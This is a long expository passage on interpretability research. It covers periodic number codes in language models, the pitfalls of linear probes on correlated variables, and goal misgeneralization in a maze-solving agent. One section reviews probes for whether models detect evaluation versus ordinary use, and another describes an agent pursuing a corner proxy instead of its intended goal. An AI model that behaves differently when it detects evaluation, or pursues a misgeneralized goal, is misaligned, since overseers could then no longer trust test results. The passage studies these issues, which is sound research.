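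A network that encodes numbers on circles may not add them as angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles but seemed to add them in two different ways. Networks with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm, while those with attention fixed at a constant used what Zhong and colleagues call the "Pizza" algorithm.

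The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 11 and 2, and both pairs add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, without multiplying cosines and sines.

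The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the two pairs have different sums. A network that uses midpoints should therefore be less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite each other. The networks with constant attention showed this pattern. In one of them, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

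Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two algorithms, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks these inputs formed a filled disc, which is the shape midpoints produce. Summed angles would have formed only the rim of a circle. They concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also gives a single account of both designs, describing them as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders.

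### Patching the helix into a calculation

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether large models use the helix. For example, they could run a model on 31 + 48, replace the activations for 31 with the helix formula's approximation of 27's vector, and measure how much this raised the output score of 75. For comparison, they also patched in the real vector, its nine main principal components (the directions along which the number vectors vary most), the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J at each method's best layer.

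| Task | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

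For addition, the helix restored 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 73% for the principal components. The helix effectively has only eight terms, since the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number. The circles did almost as well without the linear term, probably because the inputs run only from 0 to 99 and the circle with the longest period already places each one at a different point.

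The fit also worked on numbers held out from the regression, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Together, these tests are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds.

The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division it did no better than a polynomial, which has no periodic terms. The answer to the equation is the number a itself, yet the helix restored only 68% of the effect, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something the helix leaves out that helps the model repeat a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may use additional structure.

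In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b, the two numbers being added, to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the intermediate step, the multiplications of cosines and sines that would show the network adding angles. They found evidence that a helix for a + b appears after the helices for a and b, but this would also fit other ways of combining them. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they suspect that this model also uses other methods.

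GPT-J's mistakes fit a periodic code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36° apart on the circle with period 100. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that needed a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries didn't cause them.

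### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of calculation as a "bag of heuristics". The researchers looked for individual neurons that matter for arithmetic in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even. Each neuron raises the scores of some candidate answers, and it takes many neurons together to single out the correct one.

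Nikankin and colleagues defined types of rule by looking at activation patterns, then sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types. They switched off the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and less on other problems. Accuracy fell much more when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem.

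The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active for even numbers uses a feature with period 2, and one that is active for answers ending in 5 could use the circle with period 10. The neuron for 150 to 180 is harder to explain with circles alone, because the numbers from 50 to 80 have the same positions on all four, but the linear term could distinguish the two ranges. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. They acknowledge that their own categories are also human guesses, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if its pattern overlapped with that rule by more than 60%.

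The heuristics account leaves open whether the rules are as unrelated as "bag" implies. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a good deal of organisation in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where they identified 28 neurons that write to the part of the activations that controls the sum. The neurons fell into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group added up to a vector that pointed to the sum's position on the circle for that period.

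Switching off these 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if the fast circles separate numbers that lie close together on the slow ones.

### Months that the model adds in base 10

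Feucht and colleagues also studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds months. The model encodes the months on a circle, with December next to January, but it does not find the month six months after August by moving six steps round this circle. A probe for the circle of months still succeeds at the word "August", which would seem to suggest that it does.

The answer forms at the last token in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find the circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues suspected that the model was adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. To test this, they copied activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14.

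The second experiment separates the two hypotheses. On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 are both March, so a model that had only moved round the circle could not distinguish them. With the copied activations, the model gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, and it never answered with a month. In over 60% of cases it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, which is the ambiguity that circles with periods up to 100 would leave.

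### A peak without readable remainders

These experiments tested the periodic code with interventions. Some earlier studies had relied on peaks in a Fourier spectrum, but the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained had a strong peak at period 10 even though remainders could not be read from it.

They scored their probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. For remainders after division by 10, the probe of a transformer trained on the same text scored 85, equivalent to 86.5% accuracy, while the probe of the LSTM scored at chance.

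In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues removed the numbers' meaning by replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn so that each number stayed as common as before. A transformer trained on this text still had nearly the same peaks, but probes trained on it did no better than chance. The peaks can therefore come from how often people write different numbers, even if the model has learned nothing about how those numbers relate.

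They prove that a linear probe trained in the usual way cannot recover the remainder after division by T if the embeddings have no power at period T or its harmonics (the faster waves that also repeat every T). They also prove that such power does not guarantee recovery, since for any amount of it, some embeddings have at least that much and every linear probe on them is still barely better than guessing.

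To prove the second part, they gave each number n a one-dimensional embedding:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

r is the remainder after dividing n by T, and m is the number of times T goes into n. If T = 5, A = 1 and n ranges from 0 to 24, the numbers with remainder 2 are 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22.

| B | Embeddings of 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | Embeddings of 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 |
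| 5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 |

With B = 0.1, each remainder has its own stretch of the line, and a linear probe with five outputs gets every number right. With B = 5, the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most five stretches and give one answer for each, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right. For period 10 and the numbers 0 to 999, by the same argument, a linear probe gets at most 10.9% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

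The power at period 5 is the same in both rows because it depends only on how far apart the groups' averages are. Changing B moves the numbers within each group but leaves the averages 1 apart.

With B = 5, however, e(n) is n. A plain number line has power at period 5, but its spectrum slopes smoothly and has no peak there. The theorem is about the amount of power, so it does not by itself explain a visible peak like the LSTM's.

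Random noise can produce both the peak and the failure. Suppose each number from 0 to 999 has its last digit as its embedding, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 14. The noise spreads its power over about 1,000 frequencies, while the digit pattern concentrates its power in nine, so the main peak at period 10 is about 13 times as high as its surroundings. But the average embeddings for consecutive digits are only 1 apart, so the best linear probe would get only about 13% of the last digits right.

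Fu and colleagues also found that addition does not always produce a decimal code. They trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. Probes for remainders in the embeddings stayed near chance, even in a run that learned to solve new sums. Periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared reliably when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. The helix may therefore depend as much on a model's training text and how it splits numbers into tokens as on what addition requires.

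### Testing the new description

The helix needed the same scrutiny as the straight line it had replaced as the favoured description. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported a helix. For many quantities in addition and multiplication, they tested at several layers whether the quantity is decodable, what shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it.

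Whenever one shape clearly did best in the comparison, it was a torus (the product of two circles) or a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the number). This is evidence against a simple helix, but weaker evidence against the generalized helix, because the helix in the comparison had only one period.

Whether a shape belongs to the probed quantity or a related one matters more for naming the variable. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 fixes the last digit of the answer, so a probe for that digit can succeed by using a code for the product. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew. By this rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes came from a related quantity. Part of that figure follows from arithmetic, since they expected this result for quantities like the last digit. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four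 tests, though shapes that belonged to a related quantity affected the output about as often as the others.

The periodic account also fits at least one newer model poorly. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 22 directions that control the answers of Google's Gemma4-12B-it. The 11 that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Some of the difference may arise because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama can write a three-digit answer as a single token.

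Some of Gemma's remaining directions encode digits that come after the one it is about to write. Juan and colleagues took pairs of numbers with the same first digit and replaced one number with the other in 13 directions that the output step does not use to choose the current digit. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the replacement number. A probe trained only on the digit that Gemma is about to write would miss this part of the code.

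## Theory and edited texts on correlated variables

In Othello, changing the labels from colour to ownership made the linear probe much more accurate. Accuracy rarely gives such a clear signal when a probe reads a proxy, because that probe can score as well as one that reads the intended variable.

### Variables that always agree

Suppose every restaurant review in a dataset either praises both the food and the service or criticises both. The labels for food and service are then identical, so training a probe on either set gives the same weights and accuracy. Adding more reviews of this kind or using a different type of probe would not help distinguish the two.

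This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can single out one answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. Its example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, researchers can't test whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic without inputs in which one changes and the other doesn't.

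Interventions on activations can also fail to separate correlated variables. Most of the Othello edits, for example, changed colour and ownership together, so they did not distinguish between them.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other make it theoretically possible to recover a separate representation of each. In practice, so few exceptions may hardly affect a probe's accuracy.

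### Variables that mostly agree

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short argument for why accuracy can fail to reveal the difference. The target T and a nuisance variable N are each 0 or 1. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1 (0.6 in the table).

| Service (T) | Food (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | Good (1) | 1 | 1.6 |
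| Good (1) | Bad (0) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad (0) | Good (1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad (0) | Bad (0) | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes still differ, because changing the food from bad to good raises the second score by 0.6 and doesn't affect the first.

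When the two variables are correlated, AUROC stays high even if α is above 1. Suppose food matches service in 90% of reviews and α = 1.5, so food counts for more than service. The score misranks a pair only if the good-service review has bad food and the bad-service review has good food. That happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. A score based only on food still reaches 0.90, counting ties as half.

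The two middle rows of the table are more informative because food and service conflict there. With α = 0.6, the gap between these rows is 0.4, compared with 1 for the pure score. Real activations are noisy, so the smaller gap leads to more errors. A mixed score should therefore do worse on conflicting reviews well before its overall accuracy drops.

### Why training produces mixed scores

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to the nuisance even when the target is easy to read. In their theorem, the target and the nuisance occupy separate activations, and the target's activations alone classify every example correctly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the nuisance also separates those nearest examples correctly,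 the probe gives it some weight.

Four examples are enough to show this. Let p be the target's activation and m the nuisance's.

| Label | p | m | Distance from boundary, using p | Distance from boundary, using p + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Positive | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Negative | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of p always gives the right label, but the nearest examples are only 1 unit from the boundary p = 0. Giving p and the nuisance variable m equal weight puts every example 1.41 units from the boundary, so max-margin training selects the mixture over p alone. The probe uses m because it helps with the hardest examples, even though the sign of m matches the label in only half of all examples. Equal numbers in each cell therefore don't guarantee a pure probe.

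This result also weakens the test of removing a probe's direction to see whether the output gets worse. If the direction is a mixture, removing it damages other information too. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words so that it could not learn to rely on them. They then repeatedly trained a probe for negation and removed its direction. The removals should not have hurt the classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. A researcher could have mistakenly concluded from this drop that the classifier relied on negation.

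*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes are especially likely to find spurious correlations because networks have so many activations. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated the risk with an image network. They trained a probe on 50 images with an object and 50 without it, then collected 50 other images that the probe wrongly flagged as containing the object. They used these false positives as the positive examples for a second probe, so none of its training images contained the object. The second probe still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74% across 148 objects, compared with 81% for the first probe.

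The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some similarity is inevitable because the first probe selected the second one's examples. The false positives may also share real features of the object, as a donkey mistaken for a horse would. But the second probe reached 74% accuracy without a single true example, which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

### Conditional and encoding probes

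If researchers can name the rival variable, they can give it to the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B, such as the identity of a word, and another on B together with the activations:

conditional gain = performance(B and activations) − performance(B alone)

Suppose that 90 of 100 words have only one possible part of speech and the other ten have two equally likely ones. A probe given only the word gets about 95 right. Suppose also that a layer encodes the part of speech of just the ten ambiguous words. A probe on that layer alone might get 40 right, which looks much worse than the word-only baseline. A probe given both the word and the layer gets all 100 right, so the conditional gain, which is what the layer adds to the word, is about 5 correct answers.

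Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Conditioning on each word's input embedding showed that only the information already available from the embedding faded. With the same conditioning, the first contextual layer's lead over the second in ELMo shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Garg's Othello test also looked for information beyond a baseline, which was its summary of each game.

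Barez and colleagues mention word frequency as another possible proxy for part of speech. A word's identity determines its frequency, so conditioning on identity can control for both. But the gain could still come from a third variable that B leaves out. If B fully predicts the target, the gain is zero even when the network encodes the target.

Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from several sets of named features, then repeats the prediction with one set left out:

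contribution of a set = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all sets

They applied it to the language model BERT and the speech model wav2vec2. Removing either the word features or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance, but removing the word features increased it more. The syntactic features therefore explain some variance that the word features do not. It is less clear that this variance reflects grammar, because the syntactic set also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length.

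The encoding probe also makes different features easier to compare. In wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but phonetic features contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. A feature that contributes little to the variance can still be important, though. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that representations can be biased away from features that matter to a system's behaviour, which makes those features hard to find unless researchers already know what to look for.

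### Edits that change only the nuisance

Conditional and encoding probes work with whatever correlations the data contain. Klein instead used edited texts in which the nuisance changes and the target stays the same. The experiments covered four pairs of variables:

- the service and the food in restaurant reviews;
- the occupation (surgeon or nurse) and the gender of the person in a biography;
- negative sentiment and negation words in Amazon reviews;
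- negative sentiment and first-person words in Amazon reviews.

For each pair, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on those of Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in layer, training method and settings. The nuisance matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples, where 50% means no correlation.

People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews. A language model made the others, for example by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend", or by swapping the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography. Klein kept only edits that passed two other checks by language models, which tested whether the edit changed the nuisance but not the target. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

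Klein measured nuisance sensitivity as follows:

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only N changes / average gap in score between the two target classes

The gap comes from data in which T and N are uncorrelated, so the sensitivity of the score T + αN is exactly α. The next table gives the results for a 90% match in training, for only those probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's within a margin of 0.01.

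| Target | Edited nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 occupation probes were equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998, but their sensitivity to gender varied more than fourfold. Only nine of the service probes were equivalent to the best service probe. When only the opinion of the food changed, even the least sensitive of these nine moved more than halfway to the other service class.

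These probes all use activations from the same model, so the differences come from the choice of layer and probe weights. A mixed "service" score is therefore not evidence that the model fails to separate service from food.

Accuracy predicted sensitivity poorly. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 among the more accurate probes. Editing the service changed the score of every near-best service probe by roughly the full gap between the classes (0.84 to 1.19), but these probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A researcher who checked only that the score followed the service would have accepted them all.

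Another experiment came close to the case where α is above 1. Klein trained probes to detect toxic comments in data where toxicity was correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes usually ranked non-toxic comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. This result doesn't depend on the edits. The checks rejected most of them because swapping the group often changed the claim.

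### Correlation in the probe's training data

Sensitivity depended strongly on how often the nuisance matched the target in training. These are the ranges for Qwen2.5-7B, for all probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best:

| Edited nuisance | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
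| Negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| First person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

A probe's sensitivity to a correlated variable depends on the correlation in its training data, not the one in ordinary language. Negation appears in 64% of negative Amazon reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. If the natural association were responsible, the probes would have relied more on negation than on first-person words. But at a 90% match, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

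Part of this difference may come from the edits. Removing a negation can strengthen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", and this would push the score the other way. Klein therefore also compared each result with the one after uncorrelated training. The increase was 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. These ranges are much closer, but they still give no sign that natural association matters more.

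Uncorrelated training worked less well for food and service. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average shift was only 0.07, but individual food edits still moved the service score up or down by 0.25. Klein found that the food and service directions in the activations overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

A probe for service can also respond to food if their directions overlap. Suppose good service moves the activations one unit along a direction u, good food moves them one unit along v, and the cosine similarity between u and v is 0.7. The output of a probe that reads along u then changes by 0.7 when only the food changes, even if service and food were uncorrelated in its training data. A probe that reads along u − 0.7v, which is perpendicular to v, ignores food. But if the noise is the same in every direction, its service signal is only about 71% as strong relative to the noise as the signal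 along u. A probe trained for accuracy may therefore keep some sensitivity to food.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers usually choose the probe with the highest accuracy on development data, which are separate from the training and test data. Klein compared this with choosing the probe that did best on cases where the target and nuisance variables conflict. The second method requires labels for the nuisance variable but no edited texts.

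With a 90% match in training, the new rule reduced sensitivity in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.69 to 0.54 for food, from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender, and from 0.17 to 0.11 for first-person words. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012. Sensitivity for negation was already only 0.04 and did not change.

Klein also trained probes after removing the directions along which the nuisance varies within each target class. The new rule always chose one of these probes when they were available. Sensitivity then fell to 0.34 for food, 0.03 for gender, 0.07 for first-person words and about zero for negation. Sensitivity to food is still large, so the "service" score doesn't measure service alone, even with a better choice of probe.

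The rule makes sense only for choosing among probes that already predict the target well, because a score of −N also ranks the conflicting cases perfectly.

Another rule, choosing the probe whose score reveals least about the nuisance variable (N) when the target (T) is fixed, was less reliable and raised sensitivity to negation. This may be because the rule uses rankings. Without noise, the scores T + 0.1N and T + 0.9N both rank examples perfectly by N within each target class, so this measure is the same for a slight mixture as for a heavy one.

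The quality of the edits limits how precise these results are. For the restaurant reviews, human labels confirmed 94% of the edits that the checks accepted, but the checks rejected half of the correct ones. Using all the restaurant edits gave higher sensitivities. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits to be faulty. The probes were all linear, and both probed models were fairly small. Klein measured what the scores respond to in a text, which doesn't show what the models use to produce their answers.

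### Evaluation context and benchmark format

Some researchers have used linear probes as evidence that language models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Their evaluation prompts often come from benchmarks with a fixed format, such as multiple choice, while their ordinary prompts are conversational. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format by using prompts with all four combinations of the two. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

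| Context | Format | Probe trained on first and last rows | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual training data contain only the cases in the first and last rows, where the probe is almost perfect. In the middle rows, its output matches the format nearly every time. Rewriting ordinary prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the fixed template rather than formal style.

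The second probe's success is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise the source of the prompts. Both sets of ordinary prompts came from one collection of user chats, while the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The probe also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate a representation of evaluation, not that the model lacks one.

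A direction can also be very stable without being specific to the concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared directions for evaluation and deployment, built by putting the same task texts inside different wordings. Directions from two halves of the data with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Repeating an experiment on new examples therefore can't reveal a proxy that all the examples share.

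### Known concepts with adjustable correlations

Mueller and colleagues tested how well probes and sparse autoencoders work as concepts become more correlated. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. For each concept, they found the probe output or autoencoder feature that correlated most strongly with the true label.

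In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes' performance stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell, though they still did better than the autoencoders up to 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, performed steadily even at full correlation, but not as well as the probes did on less correlated data.

When Mueller and colleagues changed the best autoencoder feature for each concept, they often affected other concepts too, although most features responded to only one. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and models, so the unintended effects were larger in total, even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the autoencoders' training data.

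The edits set each feature to five times its highest normal value, and weaker edits might have been more selective. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects with probes on the last layer, so some of the apparent effect on other concepts could come from those probes. Even so, a feature that responds to only one concept in the input is not guaranteed to control only that concept.

### Designing a probe study around rival variables

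Before training a probe, researchers can list the variables that usually accompany the target in their data. In a maze, the goal may nearly always be in the same corner; in photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together; and in a set of statements, truth may go with a particular wording. For each of these variables, they need examples of all four combinations of the target and the other variable being present or absent. If ordinary data contain almost no examples of one combination, they can write new ones or edit existing ones, preferably from the same sources so that the source doesn't also correlate with the target.

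Researchers can then train the probe with equal numbers of examples in each cell and report its accuracy on the conflicting cells separately. They should also hold the target variable fixed and measure how much the probe's score changes when they edit the rival variable, using edits in both directions and placebo edits for comparison. They should check whether examples in the four cells are equally difficult, because the probe can still give weight to a rival that helps only with hard examples.

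If no available input separates two variables, researchers should report that the probe may be reading either of them or a mixture. Even a probe that passes these tests could still depend on a rival that nobody listed. Each yes-or-no variable added to a joint test doubles the number of cells needed, so one target and three rivals require 16.

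## Behaviour and channel edits in a maze-solving network

Researchers can also misname a variable without training a probe, by inferring it from a network's behaviour. One network learned to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often still went to the corner, which suggested that the network had learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Later edits to its activations showed that the network does encode the cheese's location, and that this encoding affects where the mouse goes.

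### Training with the cheese in the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The network sees a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse one step at a time from the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward and ends the episode. The walls differ from maze to maze, so the network can't succeed by memorising a route.

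In their main maze experiment, the cheese was always on the top-right square during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but "appears to optimize" a different reward from the one used in training. If the agent had got stuck or wandered about, that would have been a capability failure instead.

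Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, placing the cheese at random within a top-right area that ranged from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. Most later work uses the 5×5 version. A commenter on Turner, Mini and colleagues' blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) pointed out that, for this version, going to the corner and going to the cheese did not earn quite the same reward. In a full-sized maze, the 5×5 area has about 16 open squares, and the route to the corner passes through only some of them, so an agent that went to the corner and stopped would often miss the cheese.

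The corner was still a good proxy, because heading for it brought the mouse close to the cheese. Larger areas made the agents better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but location still influenced them until the area was quite large.

A few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to remove such a proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the maze task and varied the share of these mazes in training. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10%. At 1%, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so these mazes have little effect on training.

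Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour mazes with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. These methods repeat the exceptions more often, and in this task they all worked when 1% of the original mazes were exceptions. The share of exceptions needed depends on the task. In a platform game where the agent had to reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in 2% of levels.

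### Predicting the choice between cheese and corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran the 5×5 network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training area and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A larger sample of its behaviour shows that it had not learned only to go to the corner, although a few of its failures could give that impression.

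Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the layout of each maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used three features:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, making about 38% fewer errors than always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Perfect prediction was impossible because the network chooses its moves partly at random.

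Most of the improvement came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without this feature, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is the most surprising, because an agent that planned efficient routes would use only the number of steps. It is also the least robust. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 versions of the network, this effect vanished in three and reversed in one, while the effects of the other two features kept the same direction in all 13.

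The 1×1 and 2×2 versions did not pursue cheese outside the corner region at all. The channel experiments used the 5×5 version, so they don't show whether the 1×1 and 2×2 versions fail to encode the cheese's position or encode it without using it.

### Channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, so most of its layers slide small filters across the picture. The outputs of each filter form a grid called a channel, and each position in the grid corresponds to part of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese and picked out 11 whose high activations moved with it.

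To test whether these channels affect the agent through the cheese's position, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, swapping activations between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if all the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, these swaps changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for swaps from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

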